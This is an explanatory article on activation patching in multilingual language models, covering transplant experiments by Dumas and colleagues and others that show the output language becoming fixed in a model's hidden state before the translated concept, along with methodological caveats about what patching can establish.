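# Activation patching experiments that separate concept content from output language

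## Hidden states, translation prompts and the question behind the experiments

Activation patching is a technique for studying neural networks in which an experimenter copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and observes how the output changes. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to multilingual language models because any answer from such a model has both a content and a language. For example, to translate "cloud" into French as "nuage", a model has to identify both the concept CLOUD and the output language. The experiments test whether the model represents these separately, so that an experimenter can replace one without changing the other.

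Here, a concept is the meaning that translations of a word share. Concepts appear in capitals, so CLOUD is the shared meaning of English "cloud", French "nuage" and German "Wolke". The input language is the language of the word or text the model receives, and the output language is the language it should answer in.

### From tokens to the next word

The models are transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents and tests a browser interface that lets non-experts run activation patching. The transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the vector step by step. The smallest version of Llama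 2, the Meta model used in much of the early work, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. If $h_i^{(j)}$ stands for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ for the computation that layer $j$ performs, the rule is

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\bigl(h_{\le i}^{(j-1)}\bigr)$$

where $h_{\le i}^{(j-1)}$ is shorthand for the hidden states of tokens 1 to $i$ after the previous layer. The layer adds its result to the existing vector and does not replace it. The sequence of hidden states at one token, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: layers write into it, later layers read from it, and information stays there unless some layer removes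 it. Layers can also put different information into different directions of the vector, where the pieces need not interfere. A concept and an output language could therefore sit side by side in one hidden state.

The formula includes only states up to token $i$, so a token's state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a second part that processes each token separately.

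After the last layer, $m$, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama 2). This gives a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model computes such a prediction at every position, but when it continues a prompt of $n$ tokens, only the prediction at position $n$ is for a token that is not already in the prompt. That prediction depends on $h_n^{(m)}$ alone, so any information from earlier tokens that affects the answer must reach this last-token position through attention at some layer. For a longer answer, the model appends the new token and runs again.

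### The translation prompt and its scoring

Many of the experiments need a prompt whose next word is obvious and belongs to one language only. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, built one from a short list of word pairs that breaks off before the last translation. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, took over the template with five worked examples. From English to French it looks like this:

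```
English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"
...
English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"
English: "cloud" - Français: "
```

The examples show the task without an instruction to translate, and the label "Français" specifies the output language. The prompt ends with an open quotation mark, so the next token should be "nu", the first token of "nuage".

To score the answer, the experimenters add up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin a right answer. If $w(C^{\ell})$ is the set of tokens that can begin a word for concept $C$ in language $\ell$, then

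$$P(C^{\ell}) = \sum_{t \in w(C^{\ell})} P(x_{n+1} = t)$$

The sum is necessary because a model can often start the same word with different tokens. For "flower", Wendler and colleagues count tokens such as "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a space in front. Dumas and colleagues also count synonyms from the multilingual dictionary BabelNet, so "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count as French for SHOP. They leave out any pair of concepts whose first tokens overlap in the languages under study, since a shared token would not distinguish which concept or language the model was about to write. Wendler and colleagues had dropped words for the same reason when the translation began like the English word, as "photographier" does. The score covers only the start of a word. "Nu" counts as evidence for CLOUD, although it could also begin "nuit" (night), because the prompt makes other continuations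 unlikely.

### Transplanting a hidden state

Activation patching takes two prompts. The donor prompt supplies a hidden state and the recipient prompt receives it. (Many papers write "source" and "target", words that translation research already uses for languages.) With $D$ for the donor, $R$ for the recipient, and $n_D$ and $n_R$ for their last-token positions, a transplant at layer $j$ is the replacement

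$$h_{n_R}^{(j)}(R) \leftarrow h_{n_D}^{(j)}(D)$$

after which the remaining layers run as usual.

The choice of donor prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" locates the part of the model that processes the landmark, because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. Patching in states from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model stores the language of the prompt.

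In their first experiment Dumas and colleagues change both things at once. One of their donor prompts asks for the Italian translation of German "Buch" (BOOK), and its recipient asks for the Chinese translation of French "citron" (LEMON). The experimenter runs the donor prompt and saves the hidden state at its last token after, say, layer 14. The recipient prompt then runs up to the same layer, where the saved state overwrites the one at its last token. The other tokens of the recipient prompt keep their own states, so later layers can still read "citron" and the Chinese examples through attention. Finally the experimenter scores four possible answers:

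| Answer | Concept from | Output language from |
|---|---|---|
| 柠檬 | recipient | recipient |
| "limone" | recipient | donor |
| "libro" | donor | donor |
| 书 | donor | recipient |

The result is known in advance at both ends of the model. Both prompts end in the same quotation mark, so their vectors at this position are identical before the first layer, and the transplant changes nothing. After the last layer, the transplanted state alone determines the next-word probabilities, so the model outputs "libro" if it answered the donor prompt correctly. The experiment is informative about the layers in between, where concept and language may switch together or at different depths.

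Information is causally available in a hidden state if it changes the output when an experimenter transplants that state into another run of the model. The onset layer for a kind of information is the first layer at which a transplant carries it over. Both terms are relative to the prompts tested, because a transplant can reveal only information that differs between donor and recipient.

### Related tools

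A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to hidden states to push the output towards some property. Unlike patching, which overwrites a hidden state, steering shifts the existing one. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the hidden states for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added a multiple of the difference while a model continued "I hate you because", the continuation became affectionate.

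A function vector is a hidden state or direction that encodes a task and works on new inputs. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the outputs of a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) over prompts that demonstrate a task, then summed the averages to get such a vector. When given a single word without examples, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was right 5.5 per cent of the time on six tasks, including English-to-French translation. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 per cent. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reserves the name "task vector" for a vector obtained by a related method, which takes it directly from the residual stream.

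A feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text. Researchers find features by training a second network, for example a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to reproduce the model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary.

The logit lens reads an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to $h_n^{(j)}$, the state at an earlier layer $j$, to show which words score highest. It needs no training and does not change the model.

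### English words in the middle layers of Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to investigate whether Llama 2 works in English internally. English made up 89.7 per cent of the model's training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent, yet the model can answer in Chinese. One possible explanation is that it translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" reports tests of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks: translating a word, repeating a word, and filling the gap in a sentence that describes it. The cleanest test set was 139 Chinese words that Llama 2 stores as single tokens and whose English translations are also single tokens, so the probabilities of both words can be read off directly. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of French "fleur". The final layer gave the correct answer,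 花, but several layers earlier the logit lens showed "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

The average curves for the translation and gap-filling prompts had the same shape in all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability. English then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, and Chinese overtook it and rose steeply over the last five layers. German, French and Russian answers gave similar curves, as did Mistral-7B, a model from a different company. When the task was to repeat Chinese words, however, Chinese rose together with English or ahead of it. A small test with Estonian gave a similar result for repetition, while in translation English again came first.

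Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers of Llama 2 work in a "concept space" rather than in English. They suggested that this space lies nearer to English words than to others because so much of the training text was English. Their evidence for the distinction was a second measurement, token energy, which is how strongly a hidden state points in the directions that affect word scores, relative to a typical row of the unembedding matrix. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, token energy stayed at around 20 per cent until layer 70 and then climbed to 30 per cent, just as Chinese replaced English. Throughout the English phase, then, much of the hidden state lay in directions that do not affect the next word.

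### Why reading the states could not settle the matter

This proposal fits the data, but so do its rivals. Suppose the logit lens reads a middle layer as "flower". The model may have translated the French word into English and be about to translate it again. It may instead hold a language-neutral state for FLOWER that happens to lie close to the English word. Or the English component may be a by-product that later layers overwrite without using. The logit lens gives the same reading in each case because it measures how a state lines up with the vocabulary, not what the rest of the model does with that state. Lincroft and colleagues add that information later layers rely on may never appear among the top-ranked words.

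The word read from a hidden state also depends on the lens used. Some researchers train a lens on sample texts to correct for the difference between middle and final layers. According to *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the language of those texts affects the result. When the model Qwen3.5-9B was given a Chinese question about the capital of the United Kingdom, a lens trained on English read one of its hidden states as "London", and a lens trained on Chinese read the same state as 伦敦. Over 80 prompts, the two lenses' top words differed in 51 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the layer.

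Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found similar disagreement when they compared the plain logit lens with a trained one and with a method that ignores vocabulary and matches each hidden state to the language whose cluster of states it most resembles. The plain lens gave English the most weight. English was also less prominent in Aya-23 and Apertus, two models with more multilingual ability, than in Llama 2, so part of the 2024 finding is specific to that model. Wendler and colleagues had deliberately avoided trained lenses, since training a lens to predict the final word would have removed the signal they were looking for. Neither lens is neutral, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applies the plain one to models that reason in Japanese, treats its readings as suggestive rather than causal.

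Intervening on a hidden state gives stronger evidence than the lens that later layers use it. If an experimenter replaces the state and the answer changes from LEMON to BOOK, the later layers must have used something in the new state. Dumas and colleagues turned to patching for this reason. Others kept the lens and tested their readings with steering vectors, including Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* and Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* proposes that languages, and even code and images, share one space of meanings inside a model.

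### The two questions

Is there one concept state for all languages? In the simplest version of a yes, the hidden state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum,

$$z_{C^{\ell}} = z_C + z_{\ell}$$

with the concept part and the language part in directions at right angles to each other. An experimenter could then exchange $z_{\ell}$ and keep the concept, or the reverse. If the answer is no, German BOOK and Italian BOOK are different states, and changing the language means changing the concept too.

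The other question is at which layer the output language is determined, and whether this happens before or after the content is determined. This is relevant to language confusion, a fault in which a model answers, or continues an answer, in a language the user did not ask for. The question was still open in November 2026, when *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applied the logit lens and patching to the same prompts. It argued that models at first only default to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, which looks like an early choice of the requested language.

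## What a transplanted hidden state can and cannot prove

Both questions depend on what we can conclude when a transplant changes the answer and when it does not. Four claims about a hidden state are easy to confuse, and each requires its own evidence: that the state contains some information, that the information is causally available there, that this layer computed it, and that the model needs it there.

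### Present, available, computed, needed

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a toy network in which the first two claims come apart. The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

One could recover the input $x$ exactly from $h_1$, but $h_1$ has zero weight, so replacing it with its value from another run never changes the output. $x$ is causally available only in $h_3$. *Language Defaults Before Content* reports a similar result for closely related languages. At one depth, 50 features capture over 90 per cent of the average difference between states for writing Norwegian Nynorsk and states for writing Swedish. Yet transplanting the whole last-token state at that depth switched only 6 to 7 per cent of outputs to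 the other language, compared with 0 to 3 per cent without a transplant.

A successful transplant does not show that the layer computed the information either. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If an experimenter copies only the neuron's output into a run on random words, the answer becomes "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head copied. The same applies to a hidden state, which is the sum of everything the layers so far have written at that token. An onset layer therefore shows that the information has reached the position by then, but the model may have computed it earlier and at another token.

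Copying a hidden state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether the state is sufficient for the right answer. Copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a component responds only when two earlier components both carry the right information, restoring one of them in a failing run does nothing, but corrupting one in a successful run breaks the answer. If either of the two is enough, restoring one works and corrupting one does nothing. Real models contain such backups, so an important state can look nearly dispensable. In one study, when experimenters disabled the attention heads that normally do a task, other heads started doing it and made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

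In the BOOK and LEMON experiment, the model can answer both prompts, so one transplant gives evidence about both sufficiency and necessity. If "limone" becomes likely, the donor's state is sufficient for Italian output in that prompt. A drop in the probability of 柠檬 is weaker evidence that the overwritten state was necessary for Chinese output, because information about Chinese may still reach the last token from the examples but be outweighed by the information about Italian.

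### Why an early transplant can fail

In a hypothetical model, one direction of the last-token state determines the output language. At layer 5, an attention head reads the language labels in the prompt and adds +1 for Italian or −1 for Chinese. At layer 10, another head reads the labels again and adds +3 or −3. The probability of an Italian rather than a Chinese answer is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the final value along this direction. The donor prompt asks for Italian and the recipient prompt for Chinese.

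| Run | $s$ after layer 5 | $s$ after layer 10 | Probability of Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | +1 | +4 | 98% |
| Recipient | −1 | −4 | 2% |
| Recipient, transplant after layer 5 | +1 | −2 | 12% |
| Recipient, transplant after layer 10 | −1 | +4 | 98% |

The donor's state contains the information about Italian from layer 5 onwards. A transplant at layer 5 fails because layer 10 reads the recipient's Chinese labels and adds −3, which outweighs the +1. An experimenter who saw only the answers would put the onset at layer 10. An onset layer is therefore the first layer at which information survives what later layers add, which can be well after the information arrived. If language and concept have different onsets, one may have arrived earlier, or later layers may reread the other more often.

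The choice of score also affects where the onset appears to be. In the example, the early transplant moved $s$ halfway from −4 to 0, but the most likely answer stayed Chinese. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure differences between logits, the scores before the softmax, because the contributions of different layers roughly add up on that scale. An increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Probability curves, such as those Dumas and colleagues plot, can therefore make a gradual change look sudden. Logit differences also rise when a transplant merely damages the competing answer, so checking each answer separately is useful.

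A transplanted state can contain the relevant information even if the output is unchanged. This happened in the example above, so it would be wrong to conclude there that "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere", as Lincroft and colleagues do for unchanged outputs in their explanation for non-experts. When a transplant at the last token fails, the model may still have processed the information at an earlier token. In the early layers, the state at "citron" already holds information about the word, while the state at the final quotation mark a few tokens later may hold none.

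Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing the states at every token of one layer changes the output exactly as if the whole prompt had changed, provided the donor and recipient prompts have the same length. Replacing the state at a single token guarantees this only at the last token after the last layer. Anywhere else, the output still depends on the recipient's other tokens. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, a transplant at either word moved the answer about half as far as a transplant of the entire layer.

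Two positions can also interact, so that changing both has an effect that changing either alone does not. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally cannot detect this. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible when they patched two sites together. The interaction can be small. For one well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the effect of the later one by a median of 2.6 per cent of its usual size. *Language Defaults Before Content* patches one layer at a time and only at the last token, so it does not treat its null results as evidence that a signal is absent from the model.

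### Where to intervene, and with what

The multilingual experiments mostly use one of these three designs:

| Intervention | What a changed answer supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last-token state at one layer | Information that differs between the prompts is causally available in that state | Where the model computed it |
| Replace the states at the word's token, at one layer and all later ones | Later tokens take the concept from this token, at or after the starting layer | Which of the replaced states mattered |
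| Add a direction to a state | One direction is enough to push the output, at the strength used | Whether the model normally uses that direction |

Dumas and colleagues moved from the first design to the second because they wanted the model to produce 书, the donor's concept in the recipient's language. At the last token they never saw this answer. They therefore overwrote the states at the last token of "citron" instead, and took the new ones from a donor prompt that stops right after its own word. Because the concept seemed to reach the end of the prompt over several layers, they replaced the state at layer $j$ and at every later layer:

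$$h_{\rho}^{(k)}(R) \leftarrow h_{n_D}^{(k)}(D) \qquad \text{for all } k \ge j$$

Here $\rho$ is the position of the last token of "citron". The resulting curve runs in the opposite direction to a last-token curve. If the replacement starts early, the prompt's last token receives the donor's concept, but if it starts late, the information from "citron" has already reached that token and nothing changes. The layer where the effect fades shows when this transfer is complete. However, the recipient's context can no longer influence the overwritten states, so the experiment is further from a normal run than a transplant at one layer.

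The formula for adding a direction is:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\delta$$

The direction $\delta$ is often the difference between two average hidden states, for example one over prompts that ask for Italian and one over prompts that ask for Chinese. If adding $\delta$ changes the language and keeps the meaning, the same vector works for many different contents, which a transplant of one donor's whole state cannot show. But the result depends on the strength $\alpha$, because a small value may do nothing and a large one may produce a state the model never reaches by itself.

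Any donor may also carry general information about how to do the task, so *Language Defaults Before Content* compares donors for the same sentence with donors for other sentences and with averages.

### States outside the normal range

The inferences above assume that the model could plausibly be in the altered state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods push states away from those of normal runs: adding a difference of averages, rebuilding a state from sparse-autoencoder features, and replacing a learned part of a state. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore the directions it moves in. If it activates something that is inactive in normal runs, it undermines claims about how the model normally works.

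Grant and colleagues illustrate the second case with a small network whose states belong to class A or class B. One unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit outputs 0 for all four. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network then outputs A, as the experimenter intended, but only because of a unit that no real A state activates.

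A state copied whole from a donor run is one that the model has computed, although its new surroundings are unusual. An average over several donors is not a state the model has computed, and it is also shorter than a typical state because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. *Language Defaults Before Content* rescales its averages to the usual length to rule out size as the cause of a failure. Artificial corruption is riskier. Some earlier studies added random noise to the input to make the model fail, but Heimersheim and Nanda report that Zhang and Nanda (2023) saw the model recover the right answer when the noise was slightly weaker.

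The best direct evidence comes from Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which interventions relied on those pathways. A state's distance from normal states was a poor way to identify these interventions. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model. A better test forced the neurons in later layers back into their normal range and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. When Liu and Chen applied this test to the unmodified models, none of the successful whole-state transplants depended on out-of-range activity, and at most 0.2 per cent of the successful additions of average differences did.

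This is reassuring, but the tasks were in English. The test also caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was abnormal, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of those in which single neurons left their normal range. Patching a state from a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese one could well produce abnormal combinations.

### Dormant pathways

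Makelov and colleagues raise a related objection to patching only part of a state. Their toy network outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, so $h_1$ has no effect, and $h_2$ is always zero unless patched. If the original run has $x = 1$ and the donor has $x = 5$, replacing $h_3$ correctly changes the output to 5. But patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also changes it to 5, because the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch turns the difference between the two runs in $h_1$ into a change in $h_2$, a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

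They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to predict "Mary" rather than "John". Patching along a single learned direction in the part of layer 8 that processes each token separately removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Replacing the entire activation there slightly strengthened the preference. When they dropped the component of the direction that has no effect on the output of the next weights, the effect shrank to 13.5 per cent.

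In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that genuine directions also fail this check. Applying it to $h_3$ in the toy network leaves an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They see such effects as facts about the geometry of the states, and consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the learned direction changed at most 4.2 per cent of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a large partial shift matters, because several components usually share such a signal.

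Later results support part of each position. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes of directions trained to change the answer came through planted pathways visible in single neurons, so training does use such pathways where they exist. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of ordinary trained directions' successes showed signs of this. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part's effect can exceed the total only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training that rewards larger effects selects such parts.

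Most of the multilingual patching experiments transplant whole hidden states, which avoids this objection because it involves no training. The objection does apply to any learned "language direction", and the natural comparison is a whole-state transplant at the same place.

### Shared spellings

The score can mislead even when the intervention is sound. Dumas and colleagues leave out answers that share a first token across the languages, so their findings do not cover the many related words that begin alike, such as "citron", which means LEMON in both French and Swedish. The first token also cannot show whether the model finishes the word in the same language.

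Longer outputs allow other checks, but automatic language identification is unreliable for short texts in closely related languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* therefore also counts letters that only one of the two languages uses, such as æ and ø in Norwegian or ä and ö in Swedish. For translation from English into Kashmiri, 91.8 per cent of the outputs already counted as Hindi before any transplant, so a switch to Hindi would have been hard to detect.

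## Word translation: the output language appears before the concept

The BOOK and LEMON transplant was Dumas and colleagues' first experiment, and they describe it as exploratory. They ran it at every layer (numbered 0 to 31) of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Every prompt pair used the languages of that example, German to Italian for the donor and French to Chinese for the recipient. The words came from a list of 200 simple, drawable things. The experiment used 200 pairs chosen at random from the combinations without shared first tokens, covering 41 donor concepts and 38 recipient concepts. Many pairs therefore share a word with other pairs, so the 200 results are not fully independent.

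### Three ranges of layers

On average over the pairs, the most likely answer changed twice as the transplant moved up through the model. For BOOK and LEMON the pattern looks like this:

| Layer of the transplant | Most likely answer | Concept | Output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | LEMON (recipient) | Chinese (recipient) |
| 12–16 | "limone" | LEMON (recipient) | Italian (donor) |
| 17–31 | "libro" | BOOK (donor) | Italian (donor) |
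| none | 书 | BOOK (donor) | Chinese (recipient) |

Dumas and colleagues count layer 16 in both the second and the third range. They estimate that the concept enters the last-token state over several layers, from 16 to about 20.

The first and third rows were certain to appear at some layer, but the second was not. If language and concept had reached the last token together, the answer would have changed directly from 柠檬 to "libro". If the concept had arrived first, a range of layers would have produced 书.

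### How the model arrives at "limone"

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt. The recipient prompt contains no Italian, and the word to translate in the donor prompt is "Buch". After a transplant at layer 14, the Italian must therefore come from the transplanted state and the concept LEMON from the recipient's other tokens. At this depth the last-token state already determines the language of the answer, but the model has not yet retrieved the word to translate.

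The experiment follows a design from *Look Before You Leap* (2023), in which Variengien and Winsor found the same sequence in tasks where the model has to find an item in a text. In one example, the donor prompt asks for the city in a story, and the recipient prompt asks a different question about another story, in which Bob is in Paris. After a transplant in the middle layers, the model answers "Paris", which answers the donor's question about the recipient's story. They tested 18 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 such tasks. They concluded that the middle layers at the last token process the request and the late layers retrieve the answer from the context. When they forced the model to work in these two steps, the correct answer kept more than 70 per cent of its usual probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

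In the translation prompt, "give the Italian word" corresponds to the question and "citron" to the story. On this account, the language comes first because it is part of the instruction, and the concept comes later because the model needs the instruction before it can look up the right item. The order would then depend on the task rather than on a general priority of language over meaning. This is consistent with other researchers' finding that the order is reversed when models recall facts.

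Two studies of attention heads suggest which parts of the model might move the concept between positions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. They tested whether a head raises the probability of a word's second token before the model has written the first. The heads that did so mostly attend to the last token of the word they copy. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with average values in Llama 2 7B, the model became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense strings. Such heads could plausibly carry LEMON from "citron" to the final quotation mark.

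Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied the instruction side of translation, using whole sentences. They corrupted a prompt's worked examples either by putting the example translations into a mixture of languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much this helped. In Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the heads that helped most were largely different for the two kinds of corruption. Of the heads in the top 5 per cent for either kind, only 13 per cent were in the top 5 per cent for both.

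This is evidence that the model has separate components for the output language, but it is limited evidence about the concept. An average over many sentences cannot contain the content of any one of them, so the heads in the second list make the model preserve the meaning of its input but don't retrieve a particular meaning such as LEMON. The heads that Feucht and colleagues found are better candidates for fetching particular meanings.

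### Why 书 does not appear

The donor's state contains Italian from layer 12 and BOOK from about layer 16, so any patch late enough to transfer BOOK also transfers Italian. For the model to output 书, the donor's state would have to contain BOOK before Italian, or later layers would have to read the Chinese examples in the recipient prompt again and override the Italian. The second does not happen either, since the answer remains "libro" up to the last layer.

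The answer is therefore missing because the output language appears before the concept, so its absence is not evidence that the model's state for BOOK is tied to Italian.

If an experimenter inserts a state that carries the desired language at layer 14 and then one that carries BOOK at layer 20, the second state overwrites everything the first contributed at that position. Sándor (2025) points this out in *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models*, a student project at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, and adds vectors to the state instead. Sándor computed a vector for each language by averaging last-token states over prompts with different words but the same output language, and a vector for each concept by averaging over prompts for the same word in several languages. By subtracting the old vectors and adding new ones, Sándor could change both the language and the concept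 in the same run of Llama 3.1 8B. Dumas and colleagues instead got the model to output 书 by overwriting the states at the word itself.

### Could BOOK have arrived earlier?

Later layers can outweigh an early patch, so the donor's state might already carry BOOK at layer 14 even though the model outputs LEMON, the concept from the recipient prompt.

A further test by Dumas and colleagues makes this less likely. They used a prompt consisting of the lines "king king", "1135 1135" and "hello hello", followed by a question mark, and inserted the donor's last-token states at the question mark. Since the pattern is repetition, the model should write out whatever word it can read from the inserted state. Over 38 prompts, the Italian word for the donor's concept became readable from layer 16, which agrees with the first experiment. This prompt had no word to translate, so competition from "citron"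 does not explain why the concept failed to appear before layer 16.

A weaker trace of the concept may still be present before layer 16. One of the word-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues identified in the same model is in layer 13, in the middle of the "limone" range. If that head is active in translation prompts, some information about BOOK could reach the last token there but be too weak to determine the answer in either test.

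### What the early layers contain

Dumas and colleagues also examined why transplants in layers 0 to 11 have no effect. They kept the recipient prompts and replaced the donors with prompts that contain less and less of the translation task:

| Donor prompt | Effect on the correct Chinese answer |
|---|---|
| Same layout, but with random words in random languages, labelled only A and B | No loss in layers 0–11 |
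| Nothing except "B:" and an open quotation mark | Loss from layer 4 onwards |
| Random words, with "@" in place of every quotation mark | Loss in the earliest layers, little in layers 5–11 |
| The "@" prompt with its characters shuffled | Very low probability, though not zero |

The model still answers correctly after a transplant at layer 11 from the first donor, which contains no consistent output language. This supports the claim that the model does not need information specific to the translation task in the last-token state at that layer. Dumas and colleagues draw the slightly stronger conclusion that the state holds no such information up to this layer. It could still hold some, since later layers may read the recipient's labels again.

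When the donor is an almost empty prompt, patching starts to do damage at layer 4. Dumas and colleagues suggest that from this layer on, the quotation mark's state marks where the translated word goes. The "@" donor provides further evidence. In layers 5 to 11, its state can replace that of a quotation mark with little damage, even though the two symbols are different tokens. The states have apparently become similar because the symbols play the same role in their prompts. In Llama 2 7B, then, the last token's state first marks the place for an answer, then encodes the answer's language, and finally encodes its content.

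### Other models and longer prompts

Dumas and colleagues repeated the transplant in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Llama 2 70B. They saw the same general pattern, but "limone" rose less in the middle layers of the first three. They think this hints that these models process language and concept in more overlapping layers. Averaging could also lower the peak if the switch to Italian happens at different layers for different words. Either way, the separation is less clear in these three models than in the one used for the main result.

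Sándor replicated the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B with Russian instead of Chinese as the recipient's output language. The same three stages appeared over 200 samples, so the pattern does not depend on Chinese.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) runs a larger test, patching single layers while models translate short phrases and sentences such as "I saw the green car". The donor and recipient prompts share an input language but differ in output language, content and word order. When the correct translation is "green car" in French for the recipient and "red chair" in Dutch for the donor, patching switches Llama 3 8B's output to the Dutch word for "green" at layer 17 and to the Dutch word for "red" at layer 19. The two switches are two layers apart, compared with about four in Llama 2 7B.

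For phrases of this kind, the largest increases in probability, averaged over all language pairs, were as follows:

| Model | Donor's language, recipient's content | Donor's language and content |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 12 points, at layer 12 | 23 points, at layer 19 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 52 points, at layer 19 | 65 points, at layer 31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21 points, at layer 16 | 55 points, at layer 25 |

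The last column gives the layers where the effect peaks, not where it begins, and the peak can come long after the content has arrived. The first column is better evidence, because an answer with the donor's language and the recipient's content is only possible if the patch changes the language without changing the content. This mixed answer peaked at an earlier layer than the donor's full answer in all three models and in two further sets of sentences.

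The mGPT result makes it unlikely that the output language appears before the concept as a by-product of training mostly on English. mGPT's training text was balanced across languages, and *Separating Syntax from Language* finds no English words in its middle layers with the logit lens, unlike in the other two models. However, the effect in mGPT is small, between 4 and 12 percentage points across the three sets.

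This order holds only partly for longer texts. *Language Defaults Before Content* finds that when models translate whole sentences, a switch to English comes before the content, while the choice of another specific language comes after it.

### One concept or two words

The finding that the output language appears before the concept in word translation has good support, at least for simple prompts. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, the workshop version of the study, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) caution that conclusions about multilingual text in general require further experiments. The concepts tested were also simple, and the model may treat words with no ready translation differently, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

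Scoring answers by their first token is another weakness. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) compares whole words instead, but even then an apparent error can be a reasonable translation. For example, the model translated French "pécheur" as "fisherman" where the word list expected "sinner". Scoring mistakes probably affect the height of the curves in the first experiment more than the layers at which one answer overtakes another.

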